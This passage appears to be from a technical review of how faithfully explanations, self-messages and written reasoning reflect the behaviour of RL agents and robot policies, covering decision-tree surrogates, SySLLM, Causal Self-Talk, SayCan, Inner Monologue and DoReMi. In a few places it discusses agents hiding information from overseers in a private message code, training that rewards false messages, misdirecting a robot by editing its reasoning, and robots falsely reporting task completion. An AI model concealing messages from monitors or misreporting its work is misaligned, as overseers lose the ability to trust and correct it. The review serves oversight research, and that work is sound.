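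GPT-4 wrote explanations from the path through the tree, recorded examples of the agent's behaviour, or the current observation alone. A human expert checked 20 explanations for each condition. The hardest states were ambiguous: Search and Rescue agents would make the same move now but different moves next. The table gives the share of explanations that identified the right strategy.

| Agent's strategy | Path | Recorded examples | Current observation only |
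|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous state | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous state | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agents were trying to rescue people as quickly as possible. This was a sensible guess from the task description, but while it was usually right for Rescue agents, it was almost always wrong for the others. The explanations therefore failed when agents did not behave as the task description would suggest, which is when an overseer most needs an explanation.

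Even when given the path, GPT-4 was better at identifying the strategy than the details. For Search agents heading for a distant goal, it identified the strategy in 90% of cases, the kind of destination in 75%, and the specific room in 25%.

The path also reduced hallucination, meaning false facts or faulty reasoning in the explanation. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same method, reports these rates:

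| Agent's strategy | Path | Recorded examples | Current observation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous state | 5% | 38% | 32% |
| Search, distant goal | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| Search, goal one step away | 8% | 38% | 32% |
| Fixed route | 5% | 57% | 30% |

Giving the model recorded examples of behaviour often led to more hallucination than giving it no information about behaviour. GPT-4 was more cautious when it had only the current observation, so it made fewer false statements but also fewer useful ones.

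Part of the path's advantage may come from its format. In the 2025 experiments, the path was written in English sentences, while the other inputs listed the contents of each room as ones and zeros. In the first version of the method, only five recorded examples fitted into the prompt. Newer models accept far more text and might do better with a long record, though they could still base their explanations on what a sensible agent would do.

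### Can readers predict what the agent will do next?

Zhang and colleagues also asked 29 people, mostly university students, to predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. This is a stricter test than asking whether people like the explanation, because a convincing account of the wrong strategy should lead to wrong predictions.

People predicted significantly better with the path-based explanations than with no explanation, with explanations from recorded examples, or with a plain list of the path's conditions. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times as high, although the paper's main text and appendix differ on which figure belongs to which comparison. The path-based explanations did not differ significantly from a human expert's, but this result depends on only 16 pairs of answers in which one was right and the other wrong, which is too few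 to show that the two kinds of explanation are equally good.

The participants did not significantly prefer the path-based explanations to those from recorded examples, even though the path-based ones had helped them far more. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of some other agent. Participants also could not reliably detect hallucinations, as the errors they marked were not significantly related to the real ones. In the 2023 study, 40 people preferred the path-based explanations, but Zhang and colleagues found that hallucinations made no significant difference to their choices.

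Good predictions do not prove that the explanation is right either. When GPT-4 predicted the next move of Fixed agents from its own explanations, the version given recorded examples was correct 65% of the time, though it had identified the strategy in only 5% of cases. It had detected the agents' north-south movement but not the cause. When given the path, GPT-4 identified the strategy 80% of the time but predicted only 40% of the moves, because a path covers only the conditions behind the current action.

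### True of the tree, false of the policy

An explanation drawn from a path through the tree can describe the tree accurately and still be wrong about the policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are not guaranteed to match how the policy actually makes decisions. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, just as people get by with rough ideas of why their pets do things. This is reasonable for someone who works alongside a robot and wants to know where it is going, but an overseer looking for faults needs to know where the tree and the policy differ.

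The researchers measured how often the two chose the same action over 5,000 simulated episodes. In the search-and-rescue task, agreement was 100% for Fixed agents and between 83% and 96% for the others. It was 78% in a version of Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent must find a red ball. Since the BabyAI agent has only three actions, random guessing would match it about a third of the time.

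The system gives an explanation only when the tree and the policy choose the same action. This check helps to avoid incorrect explanations, but it compares only actions, not the reasons for them. Suppose the delivery robot's log has no column for floor colour. The best tree then uses the battery and the person, and it matches the policy in 995 of the 1,000 moments. In the 95 doorways with a person, the tree and the policy both choose left, so the system explains that the robot turned to avoid someone. In the 5 empty doorways, the tree predicts "straight on", which doesn't match the policy's action, so the system gives no explanation.

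With 99.5% agreement, every explanation of a left turn is false. The check makes this harder to notice because it removes the five cases that might have made an overseer suspicious. Such a system should therefore record each disagreement and show it to the overseer.

A tree can only use the features its builders chose to record. The Pacman agent's state, for example, consists of nearby walls and ghosts, the direction of the closest food, and whether the ghosts are frightened. Zhang and colleagues note that their method does not work on raw images, and they expect it to work better for explanations such as "the robot went to the kitchen" than for explanations of detailed motor commands. For a robot that steers by camera, someone would have to decide in advance which features of the scene might matter, and could easily leave out an important one, such as the floor.

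Rare states are a problem even when the right features are in the log. If a fraction r of all states are rare, overall agreement is

A = (1 − r) × A_common + r × A_rare

If emergencies make up 1% of states and the tree matches the policy in 96% of the others, overall agreement is about 95% even if the tree is wrong in every emergency. A tree fitted to ordinary operation is unlikely to have a branch for emergencies, because adding one would barely improve overall agreement. Overall agreement is therefore almost no evidence of how well the tree matches the policy in emergencies, and an overseer has to create emergencies in a simulator and measure agreement in them separately.

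An intervention test, such as covering the dark tile, can then check the reason. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations of alternative events while writing the explanation. Compared with other methods, this raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% and the accuracy of predictions about agents' goals by 23% for four of the language models. Predictions of actions were about as accurate as before.

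The textual explanations also need testing, since a language model can produce a wrong explanation from an accurate tree. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) converts textual explanations back into rules and measures the rules' fidelity and their performance in the agent's environment. If the rules give different actions from the policy, the text is incomplete or wrong.

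*Translate Policy to Language* trains the language model that writes the explanations, using rewards designed to reflect human judgements. It proves, under mild assumptions, that the learned rewards stay close to real human ones. But human judges in the search-and-rescue studies could not reliably tell false explanations from true ones, so a reward that matches their judgements perfectly could still favour convincing but false explanations.

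### Summaries of a whole policy

An explanation of one move may give an overseer little idea of how an agent generally behaves. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, which summarises a whole policy in text. For simple grid worlds, it records 50 episodes and uses fixed rules to convert each observation and action into words. GPT-4-turbo then writes several summaries of the record. If the record is too long, the model summarises it in parts and then combines the results.

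To choose one summary, the system converts each into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning and averages the vectors. It picks the summary whose distance from the average is in the middle of the range, because the closest ones tend to be too general and the furthest too specific. A typical summary is that an agent turns towards the nearest key or door, or that it opens the red door before the blue one.

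To measure faithfulness, six graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote summaries of their own. The researchers divided all the summaries into separate claims. A full match between claims counts as 1, a partial match as 0.5 and no match as 0. The two measures are:

Recall = total match score of the expert's claims / number of the expert's claims

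Precision = total match score of SySLLM's claims / number of SySLLM's claims

If an expert makes ten claims and SySLLM's summary fully matches seven and partly matches two, recall is (7 + 2 × 0.5)/10, or 0.8. For precision, the experts also judged the SySLLM claims they had not made themselves, so a correct observation an expert had overlooked could still count.

Recall averaged 0.840 and precision 0.839 across eight agents. An agent trained to unlock a door efficiently had the lowest recall, at 0.687, and one that avoids moving obstacles had the lowest precision, at 0.769. All the experts who judged one agent rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

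These are somewhat limited measures of behavioural faithfulness. The experts watched two minutes of video to judge a summary of 50 episodes, so they may have rejected true claims about things they had not seen and accepted false ones that sounded right. They also could not test causes, for example by swapping the red and blue doors to see whether the agent responds to colour or position.

Admoni and colleagues also compare the claims with performance statistics, but these are often too general to help. They support the claim that the agent turns towards the nearest key or door by citing its 93% success rate and short episodes. An agent that chose its targets in some other way could have the same results. A better check would be to find the moments in the log when two objects were in view and count how often the agent turned towards the nearer one.

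### Text compared with example episodes

The main alternative to a written summary is to show people examples of the agent's behaviour. Admoni and colleagues compared SySLLM's written summaries with videos from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects important and varied moments from recorded episodes. In a study with 192 people, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent, and participants rated it higher on every quality, including accuracy and completeness.

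The participants then read a summary or watched a highlights video and chose which of three short clips showed the same agent. Both groups did better than chance, and there was no significant difference between them for any of the three agents. For one agent, whose field of vision was restricted, those who read the summary were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

Participants' comments in the 2025 version of *From Actions to Words* suggest one source of this confidence. One wrote that the text "describes information that isn't visible in the video", and another believed that it revealed the strategies and code the agent was using. The summariser had no access to the agent's code or internal computation, and inferred the strategies from observations, actions and rewards, much as a viewer would have to.

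Written explanations can help people do better on tests of specific facts. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) combined summaries of a team's behaviour with answers to questions such as when an agent does something or why it did not. People who used these explanations answered questions about the agents significantly better.

*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) acknowledges that the more abstract and fluent a summary becomes, the harder it is to tell whether it is faithful. A claim such as "the agent avoids obstacles" covers thousands of moves, and a few exceptions do not clearly make it false. SySLLM is designed to find recurring patterns rather than isolated actions, so it may leave out a dangerous exception that appears in the record.

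A rare dangerous action will often be missing from the record. If an agent does something dangerous in one episode out of 500, the chance that 50 recorded episodes contain no example is (1 − 1/500)^50, or about 90%. For Crafter, a more complicated game inspired by Minecraft, the researchers recorded only five episodes per agent, which would raise the chance to 99%. The highlights videos drew on 300 episodes, which would lower it to 55%.

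## Causal Self-Talk: an agent trained to act on its own messages

A decision tree or language model that explains an agent from its recorded behaviour can only be used to infer what happens inside the policy. Engineers can instead train a decoder, a small network that translates the agent's internal state into words or labels. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) point out that a decoder shows what information is present in the agent, but not whether the agent uses it. The DeepMind researchers trained an agent to depend on its own messages, so that each message could affect its later behaviour. The agent is a small network that acts in a simulated 3D building. It contains no large language model, and they trained the part that writes messages together with the part that acts.

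### Why readable information may go unused

The delivery robot that turns left at dark tiles illustrates the problem. Its network may well represent whether a person is in view, since scenes with people look different from empty ones. A decoder could then correctly report whether a person is there at almost every doorway, even though the robot's turn depends only on the tile.

In the notation of Roy and colleagues, the agent has a memory m_t, which it updates with each new observation x. It chooses its actions from the memory, and the decoder produces a message z_t from the same memory:

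m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, m_t)

π_t = h(m_t)

z_t ∼ g(m_t)

The message does not appear in the first two equations, so replacing it cannot change what the agent does. The message therefore cannot be causally faithful, though it can still be behaviourally faithful, which the researchers call correlational faithfulness.

The obvious repair is to give the agent its own message as an extra input:

m_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t], m_t)

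This re-routed decoder hardly helped. The message comes from the memory, so it adds little or nothing to it, and training doesn't push the agent to use the message. Robot models that write a plan before acting have the same problem.

### Sending the message to an earlier self

A message is useful only to a recipient that lacks the information in it. Roy and colleagues create such a recipient by returning the agent to an earlier state of its own memory. The method, Causal Self-Talk (CST), has four steps:

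1. The agent acts normally for a while, and the decoder writes a message z_t from its current memory.
2. The training procedure replaces that memory with an earlier one, m_t′, from the same episode.
3. The agent receives the message and the next observation, and combines them with the old memory to form a new one, f([x_{t+1}, z_t], m_t′).
4. Training adjusts the agent so that it can continue successfully from there.

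In the experiments, the agent's memory was always reset to its state at the start of the episode, so the agent lost everything it had learned since then except what the message contained.

The three variants differ in what counts as continuing successfully. In CST-RL, the reset happens while the agent is running, with a probability of 3% at each step, and reinforcement learning rewards the agent for doing well afterwards. The other two use recordings of earlier behaviour, so the agent never has to act with a reset memory during training. CST-MR, for memory reconstruction, penalises the distance between the memory rebuilt from the message and the real one:

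L_MR = ‖m′_{t+1} − m_{t+1}‖²

CST-PD, for policy distillation, compares behaviour instead of memory. It penalises the reset agent for choosing actions with different probabilities from those of the agent with its full memory:

L_PD = Σ_{Δt>0} γ(Δt) × D_KL(π_{t+Δt} ‖ π′_{t+Δt})

Here π′ is the reset agent's policy, and γ sets the weight of each future step. As a simplified example, suppose the agent with its full memory has a 90% chance of going to the red room and a 3.3% chance of going to each of three other rooms. A reset agent that ignores the message might choose each room 25% of the time, which gives a penalty of about 0.95. If it uses the message to reproduce the original probabilities, the penalty is zero.

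### Four ducks and a replaced message

The researchers tested CST on a task called DaxDucks, set in a building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room has a different wall colour and contains an identical duck. Each duck has one of four invented tags: "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". The agent starts in the centre with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai", and can read a duck's tag only by entering its room and looking at it. After it touches any duck, it returns to the centre and receives a new instruction. There is a 10% chance that the tags are shuffled between trials. To score well, the agent must remember where it saw each tag and notice when the tags have moved.

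Messages took one of two forms. The first was a set of four labels, one for each tag, giving the room where that tag should be. The second was a sentence about the tag in the current instruction, in the form "The gavagai is in the red room." The researchers trained both forms on the tags' true locations. But after a shuffle that the agent has not yet seen, an accurate report of its memory would still give the old room, where the agent would probably go.

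Roy and colleagues measured correlational faithfulness by checking how much probability the message gave to the room the agent visited next. To measure causal faithfulness, they started each trial by inserting a message that placed the requested tag in a random room, then counted how often the agent went there. An agent whose choice was unrelated to the message would match it about one time in four.

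CST and the plain decoders had similar correlational faithfulness, so an overseer who only compared messages with behaviour would have had little reason to prefer one to the other. Replacing the message revealed a large difference:

| Method | Effect of replacing the labels | Effect of replacing the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain decoder | None possible | None possible |
| Re-routed decoder | Barely above chance | Little or none |
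| CST-RL | Large | Largest of the three variants |
| CST-PD | Large | Moderate |
| CST-MR | Large | Ineffective, or disrupted learning of the task |

Sentences worked less well than labels overall, perhaps because a sentence covers only one tag and the labels cover all four. This may also explain why CST-MR failed. It must rebuild the whole memory, which in this agent is a network layer of 512 units, and one sentence about one duck cannot contain enough information for that. CST-PD needs only enough information to reproduce the behaviour.

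The researchers also used messages to steer the agent. They shuffled the tags before every trial, which would normally force the agent to search, and inserted a message with the correct locations. Agents trained with CST could use it to find the right duck and earn more reward, and CST-RL again worked best.

CST-RL trains messages to be useful to an agent seeking reward. In DaxDucks the most useful message is a true one, but Roy and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold elsewhere. If a false message made the reset agent perform better, for example by making an overcautious agent bolder, CST-RL would train the agent to send it. CST-PD is safer in this respect because its training target is the agent's existing behaviour, whether or not that behaviour earns the most reward.

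### Other routes for the information

CST lets an overseer test the agent's claim by changing it, and correct the agent in words. The test in DaxDucks is limited, though, because replacing a message worked only when the agent's memory was also reset to its starting state. The result shows that the agent follows the message when it has no memory of the ducks. In normal operation it has both the message and the memory, and they usually agree, so the memory could still determine its choice. An overseer who corrected a message without erasing the memory might therefore find that nothing changed.

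Resetting to more recent memories during training could help, because the agent would learn to combine a message with a partly outdated memory. Roy and colleagues propose this for more complex environments, where no message could contain everything the agent needs, but they did not test it.

The reset also leaves the current observation in place, so CST makes an agent depend on its messages for information it must remember, but not for what its camera currently shows. The agent cannot see the tags from the central room, so it needs either its memory or the message. The delivery robot, however, can see the tile. If engineers trained it with CST and a vocabulary that covered only people, it could ignore its message and keep turning at tiles after its memory was erased, with a training penalty close to zero.

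Even for remembered information, someone must decide in advance what the messages can cover and supply correct labels for training. Four tags and four rooms allow only 16 sentences of the intended form, all about locations. None expresses a goal or a plan, which a full answer to "Why did you do that?" might need. It is still an open question how reliable the messages are in unfamiliar situations that had no such labels.

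A message could also carry information that people do not notice. The four labels allow 4⁴, or 256, combinations, but only 24 of them put each tag in a different room. An agent could in principle use the other 232 as a private code. Training on the true locations discourages this, but a system that writes whole paragraphs has far more ways to do it.

CST requires access to the agent's training. The researchers suggest that engineers could fine-tune an existing agent, perhaps changing only the part that updates its memory. A company that buys a finished policy and adds a language model to it usually could not make even that limited change.

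### Removing the question from a language model's view

Text-only language models allow a stricter version of the idea. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, had a model read a question and write out its reasoning, then removed the question, so that the model had to answer from the reasoning alone. This closes the route that CST leaves open, because the original input is no longer available. The training reward is

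R = ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′)

where π′ and reasoning′ come from the model before this training. Reasoning earns a high reward if it makes the correct answer more likely than the untrained model's reasoning does.

The restriction cost less accuracy than one might expect. The table compares it with similar training in which the model could still see the question:

| Test | Before training | Question visible | Question removed |
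|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

When the researchers corrupted the reasoning, the models trained without the question lost more confidence in the correct answer, so they depended more on the text. To look for hidden codes, the researchers also gave one model's reasoning to other models. The reasoning helped Mistral, Phi and even the much older GPT-2, which is good evidence against an elaborate code because other models would be unlikely to benefit from one. However, reasoning that simply states the answer would pass the same test.

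A robot cannot work this way, because it needs fresh camera images to control its movements. Engineers can still withhold the goal from its control policy. In *R^3* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model receives a goal, such as arranging blocks in a V shape, reasons about it, and sends a short instruction to a fixed, separately trained policy. The policy receives the instruction and the current scene but not the overall goal, so it can pursue the goal only through the instruction.

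The reasoning behind the instruction has no such guarantee. The policy never receives it, and part of the training reward comes from another model's judgement of whether the reasoning explains the instruction. That judgement is closer to a test of plausibility. Wu and colleagues do report that reasoning improved performance in their simulated tasks, based on experiments that varied how much the model could reason. They also note that in earlier robot models, most of the benefit came from training on reasoning, and generating it at run time added little.

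### Training robots to announce their actions

Other researchers have trained a single system to produce words and actions together. *Thought Cloning* (2023) trained an agent in BabyAI to imitate both the actions in demonstrations and the synthetic thoughts that accompanied them. Checking the agent's thoughts made it possible to prevent unsafe behaviour almost perfectly. This check requires the thoughts to reliably predict the next action, but not to cause it.

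In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) trained PaliGemma, a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters, on recordings of a robot arm pushing blocks around a table. This single network outputs both a sentence, such as "move green circle towards center", and codes for a small movement. The researchers hoped that learning the two together would improve both.

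Their evidence for this is weak. They compared the model's movements with an expert's recorded movements but did not have the model control a robot. In the best result, the average cosine similarity between the model's movements and the expert's rose from 0.01 to 0.16 when the model also produced a sentence. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so even the better model's movements were only weakly aligned with the expert's. In another comparison, movements were slightly more accurate when the model produced them before the sentence, an order in which the sentence cannot have caused the movement. Wulff and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the sentence matches the movement.

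### Contradictory reasoning on a real robot arm

None of these robot studies uses CST's memory reset, which appears not to have been tried with a large language model and a physical robot. Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt to train a robot to depend on text, in *ARC*. They used a vision-language model to add written reasoning to about 75,000 recorded robot episodes, then fine-tuned existing robot models on the annotated episodes. The reasoning describes the situation, the next action and the effect it should have.

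With correct reasoning alone, the actions of the VLA π0.5 changed little when the researchers gave it reasoning that conflicted with the scene. This is the problem of the re-routed decoder again, in a much larger model. They therefore replaced about 5% of the training texts with ones that contradicted the demonstrated action, such as an order not to grasp the target object, and added a penalty:

L_cf = E[max(0, m − d)²]

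Here d is the average difference between the model's action and the demonstrated one, and m is a margin of 0.3. If the action under the contradictory text differs from the demonstration by 0.1, the penalty is 0.04. The penalty is zero if the difference is 0.3 or more. A larger model, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, already responded to conflicting text, and the penalty gave it no measurable benefit.

The penalty teaches the robot to respond to the text but not how to respond, because it only pushes the robot away from the demonstrated action. If the text forbids grasping a cup, the robot could satisfy the penalty by knocking the cup over just as well as by leaving it alone. CST-PD instead trains the agent towards the behaviour that the message should produce.

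With vague instructions, the complete method raised π0.5's success rate on a simulated benchmark from 15.2% to 45.1%, and on real robots it raised success by 82.2 percentage points. These gains show that the text and training help the robot, but they don't measure how closely its actions follow the text. At run time, a separate language model writes the text from the camera images, so it is not the robot's account of itself. The method uses a separate model because the robot models were less reliable at writing such reasoning than at using it. In one real-world run, new text arrived about once a second while the robot received 15 commands a second. If new text fails a check of its format or length, the robot continues with the old text. An overseer can therefore read text that influences the robot, but it may describe a scene that has already changed.

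### Replacing a robot model's reasoning

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a single model that writes reasoning before each run of ten actions. Their replacement test was much like the one in DaxDucks. They used ten simulated tasks that share one tabletop scene, so the image alone does not show which task to do. They changed the objects named in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 episodes for each combination.

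| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning helped the robot succeed in many episodes despite a wrong instruction, so the reasoning clearly influences the actions. But the researchers had predicted that the success rate would come within 5 to 15 points of normal, and it was 38 points below. When the instruction was correct but the reasoning named the wrong object, the robot still completed the task in about three quarters of episodes. In those episodes, someone supervising the robot by reading its reasoning would have expected it to do something else.

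The test may understate the influence of wrong reasoning, because many of the substituted objects were not in the scene, so the robot could not have acted on them. Wrong reasoning lowered success by only 3.2 to 6.2 points in three other sets of tasks, where the scene or the task format leaves less for language to determine. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From* (2026) runs a similar test on navigation and takes the replacement text from the model's own earlier outputs, which reduces the risk of unnatural substitutions.

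The timing of a replacement also matters. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that reasoning text substantially influences an agent's choice, but less so as the agent comes to favour one action more strongly. Replacing text late in the reasoning could therefore have no effect, even though the earlier text influenced the choice.

An agent that depends on its own messages will also follow bad ones. Trinh and colleagues note that anyone who can edit the reasoning can misdirect the robot without touching the instruction or the camera, and that common safeguards check only the instruction. Some training aims instead to make agents less dependent on the reasoning they are given. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a language-model agent in a text-based household game received false arguments for the worse of two actions. Training reduced how often it followed them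 from 81.75% to 28.25%. The trained agent is harder to mislead, but it would look less faithful by the measure used for CST because it more often acts against the reasoning placed in its context.

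## SayCan: a language model that chooses among a robot's trained skills

SayCan, a robot system that Google presented in 2022, connects a planner to a set of control policies that were trained entirely separately. The planner is PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters and no robot training, and the policies are a library of skills for a wheeled robot with one arm (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, 2022). PaLM directs the robot through the names of skills, such as "pick up the sponge". Newer systems have surpassed SayCan but have not solved its main problem, which is that the planner receives no signal of whether a skill worked. Language models that direct robots in 2026 still often report success after failing.

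### Multiplying two scores

Each skill has a policy, a short text label and a value function. Ahn and colleagues used imitation learning to train the policy for picking up objects, on 68,000 demonstrations that people recorded by remote control over 11 months and 12,000 successful attempts by the robots themselves. They trained the value function by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its output estimates the chance that the skill will succeed from the current state. Imitation gave better movements, but they needed reinforcement learning to get a value function. The value function therefore estimates the chance of success for a different policy from the one that moves the arm.

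At each step, the system chooses the skill π with the highest product of two probabilities:

π = arg max_{π ∈ Π} p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) × p(ℓ_π | i)

Here Π is the set of skills, i is the user's instruction, s is the current state and ℓ_π is the skill's label. The language model supplies p(ℓ_π | i), the probability that the skill is a useful next step. The value function supplies p(c_π | s, ℓ_π), the probability that the robot will complete it. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that a failed skill makes no progress.

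PaLM scores skill labels rather than writing the plan freely. It receives 17 sample plans and the instruction, and computes how likely each label is as the next item in a list that begins "I would: 1." The robot performs the selected skill, the system adds its label to the list, and PaLM scores all the labels again. The process ends when the selected label is "done".

The project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* describes a case in which the value function overrules PaLM's first choice. Suppose a user has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

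| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Put down the sponge | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

PaLM alone would choose to pick up a sponge that the robot has not yet found. Multiplying PaLM's score for each skill by the skill's value function makes the robot look for a sponge first. In the experiments, removing the value functions lowered the share of correct plans from 84% to 67% overall, and from 64% to 18% for instructions that depend on where the robot is and what it is holding.

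These scores are more useful to an overseer than a narrator's explanation because they determine the choice. Raising the 0.07 to 0.9 would change what the robot does next. The scores do not show why PaLM or the value function produced those numbers, or how the policy will move the arm. SayCan chooses only among skills, but some later systems also choose among sampled motions.

### Correct plans and completed tasks

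Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions, ranging from a single skill to sequences of ten or more. They tested it in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. Three people judged whether the chosen skills could fulfil the instruction, regardless of how well the robot performed them. Three people also watched the robot and judged whether it had done the task. For both judgements, two votes out of three counted as success.

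| Instructions | Correct plan, mock kitchen | Task done, mock kitchen | Correct plan, real kitchen | Task done, real kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |
| Single skill | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Steps spelled out by the user | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
| Long tasks | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |

If every completed task had a correct plan, about 88% of the correct plans led to a completed task in the mock kitchen and 74% in the real one. Someone who read a correct plan in the real kitchen therefore could not rely on the robot to finish the task. In a further test with 21 requests involving drawers, every plan was correct, but the robot completed only 33% of the tasks. It often failed to open the drawer wide enough or to close it fully.

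SayCan's text reliably indicates which skill the robot will start, because the program starts the skill whose label it has chosen. The text is a much less reliable guide to the result, since the robot may start "Put the coke in the drawer" and leave the can on the floor.

A good value function would predict this, but the drawer skills had no learned one. Ahn and colleagues instead used a rule that treats every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot is next to the drawer, so its output did not reflect that two out of three drawer tasks would fail.

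### After a failed grasp

If the robot finds the sponge but closes its gripper just beside it and lifts nothing, the system still adds "pick up the sponge" to the list. The list now implies that the robot is holding the sponge, so PaLM gives "bring it to you" a high score. The value of that skill depends on the distance to the user. "Put down the sponge" comes next. Ahn and colleagues set its value at 1.0 in all states, so only PaLM's scores, which are based on the text, make putting down follow picking up. "Done" has a fixed value of 0.1, so the system selects it once PaLM scores everything else very low.

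None of these values depends on whether the gripper is holding anything, so the robot can stop in front of the user with an empty gripper even though its list of steps ends in "done".

The robot has some chance of recovering because the sponge is still on the counter, so the value of picking it up remains high. But PaLM is unlikely to assign a high probability to repeating a step already on the list. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan cannot easily react when a skill fails despite a high value.

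The underlying problem is that SayCan uses one list as both the plan and the record of what happened, so an item looks the same whether or not the skill worked. "Done" can also be wrong when every skill has worked. Most failures on long tasks came from PaLM ending the list too early, for example after the robot had brought only one of two objects.

### Feedback after each skill

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) first fixed this by adding short texts to the planner's list after each skill, such as "success: no" or the names of the objects in view. PaLM could then repeat the step or choose another one without further training.

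The success detector for the kitchen robot used two models. The first compared images from before and after the robot attempted a skill and estimated the probability that the named skill had succeeded. The second used the same images to pick the skill that best matched the change. The detector reported success only if the first model's estimate passed a threshold and the second model picked the attempted skill. The second model was meant to reduce false reports of success.

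Huang and colleagues ran 120 trials, and in some of them people deliberately made skills fail.

| Trials | SayCan | With success detection | With success detection and object names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Manipulation and driving, disturbed | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All trials, disturbed or not | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

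The results in the last column are better than an automatic system could have achieved, because a person supplied the object names. Huang and colleagues tried two automatic recognisers. One missed 28% of the objects, and about 60% of the other's detections were wrong.

If the detector misses a success, the robot wastes time on another attempt. If it reports a false success, the planner continues as though the step had worked, as SayCan would, but with a record that appears to confirm it. In a separate tabletop test, the detector accepted a 4 cm block if it was within 3 cm of the target, because the camera's estimate of the block's centre was imprecise. A block more than 2 cm off centre will tip over, so the detector could accept a bad placement. The planners also sometimes ignored accurate feedback and chose skills for objects that were not there.

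Checking whether each step worked also doesn't show whether the whole task has succeeded. In a simulated test, the robot had to stack all the blocks while the researchers added noise to its camera and movements. It succeeded in 4% of trials when the planner received only the object names, 10% when the planner also learned whether each step had worked, and 26% when it instead received a list of the subgoals that were currently met. The list helps when a later move knocks over the tower, because the earlier steps would still be recorded as successes.

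### Checks while a skill is running

If a robot drops a box at the start of a long walk, a check at the end of the walk detects the drop late. In *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the language model writes conditions along with each step. If the robot has picked up a box and the next step is "go to the table", the condition is that the robot is holding the box. Every 0.2 seconds, a separate vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about each condition from the camera image. If an answer is no, the robot abandons the skill, and the language model chooses a new step with the broken condition added to its input.

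Guo and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm and on simulated and real humanoid robots. The humanoid's walking policy was trained with reinforcement learning, separately from both language models. The table shows success rates on the humanoid, with the simulated tasks at their highest level of disturbance. The last column shows results with a detector that they fine-tuned on 128 image-text pairs.

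| Task | SayCan | Inner Monologue | DoReMi | DoReMi, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles, simulated | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Moving a box, simulated | 42% | 46% | 94% | 96% |
| Collecting food, simulated | 18% | 21% | 37% | 91% |
| Collecting food, real | – | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Stacking blocks, real | – | 10% | 20% | 80% |

Guo and colleagues chose disturbances that happen in the middle of a skill, which favours their method, but a further comparison isolates the benefit of earlier feedback. When they gave Inner Monologue perfect feedback at the end of each skill, it moved the box in 96% of trials, as often as the fine-tuned DoReMi. It took 61.2 seconds instead of DoReMi's 37.3, however, because the robot finished its walk before going back. With obstacles, perfect feedback at the end of each skill left success unchanged at 40%.

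In cluttered scenes, the quality of the detector matters more than how often it runs. The error counts for collecting food appear to show that the original detector missed 8 of 33 broken conditions and raised false alarms in 27 of 105 cases where the conditions held. Fine-tuning reduced the misses to 1 and the false alarms to 6. Running the detector repeatedly should make up for some misses, but it will probably repeat its mistakes because consecutive images are nearly identical. If its errors were independent, a detector that missed a quarter of broken conditions would miss five times in a row only 0.1% of the time. False alarms are less serious because the language model can choose the same skill again.

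The checks also cover only the conditions that the language model includes. For example, the condition "the robot is holding the box" can remain true while the robot walks to the wrong table. Google's later Gemini Robotics models also track progress towards the goal, which partly addresses this gap.

### False claims of completion in 2026

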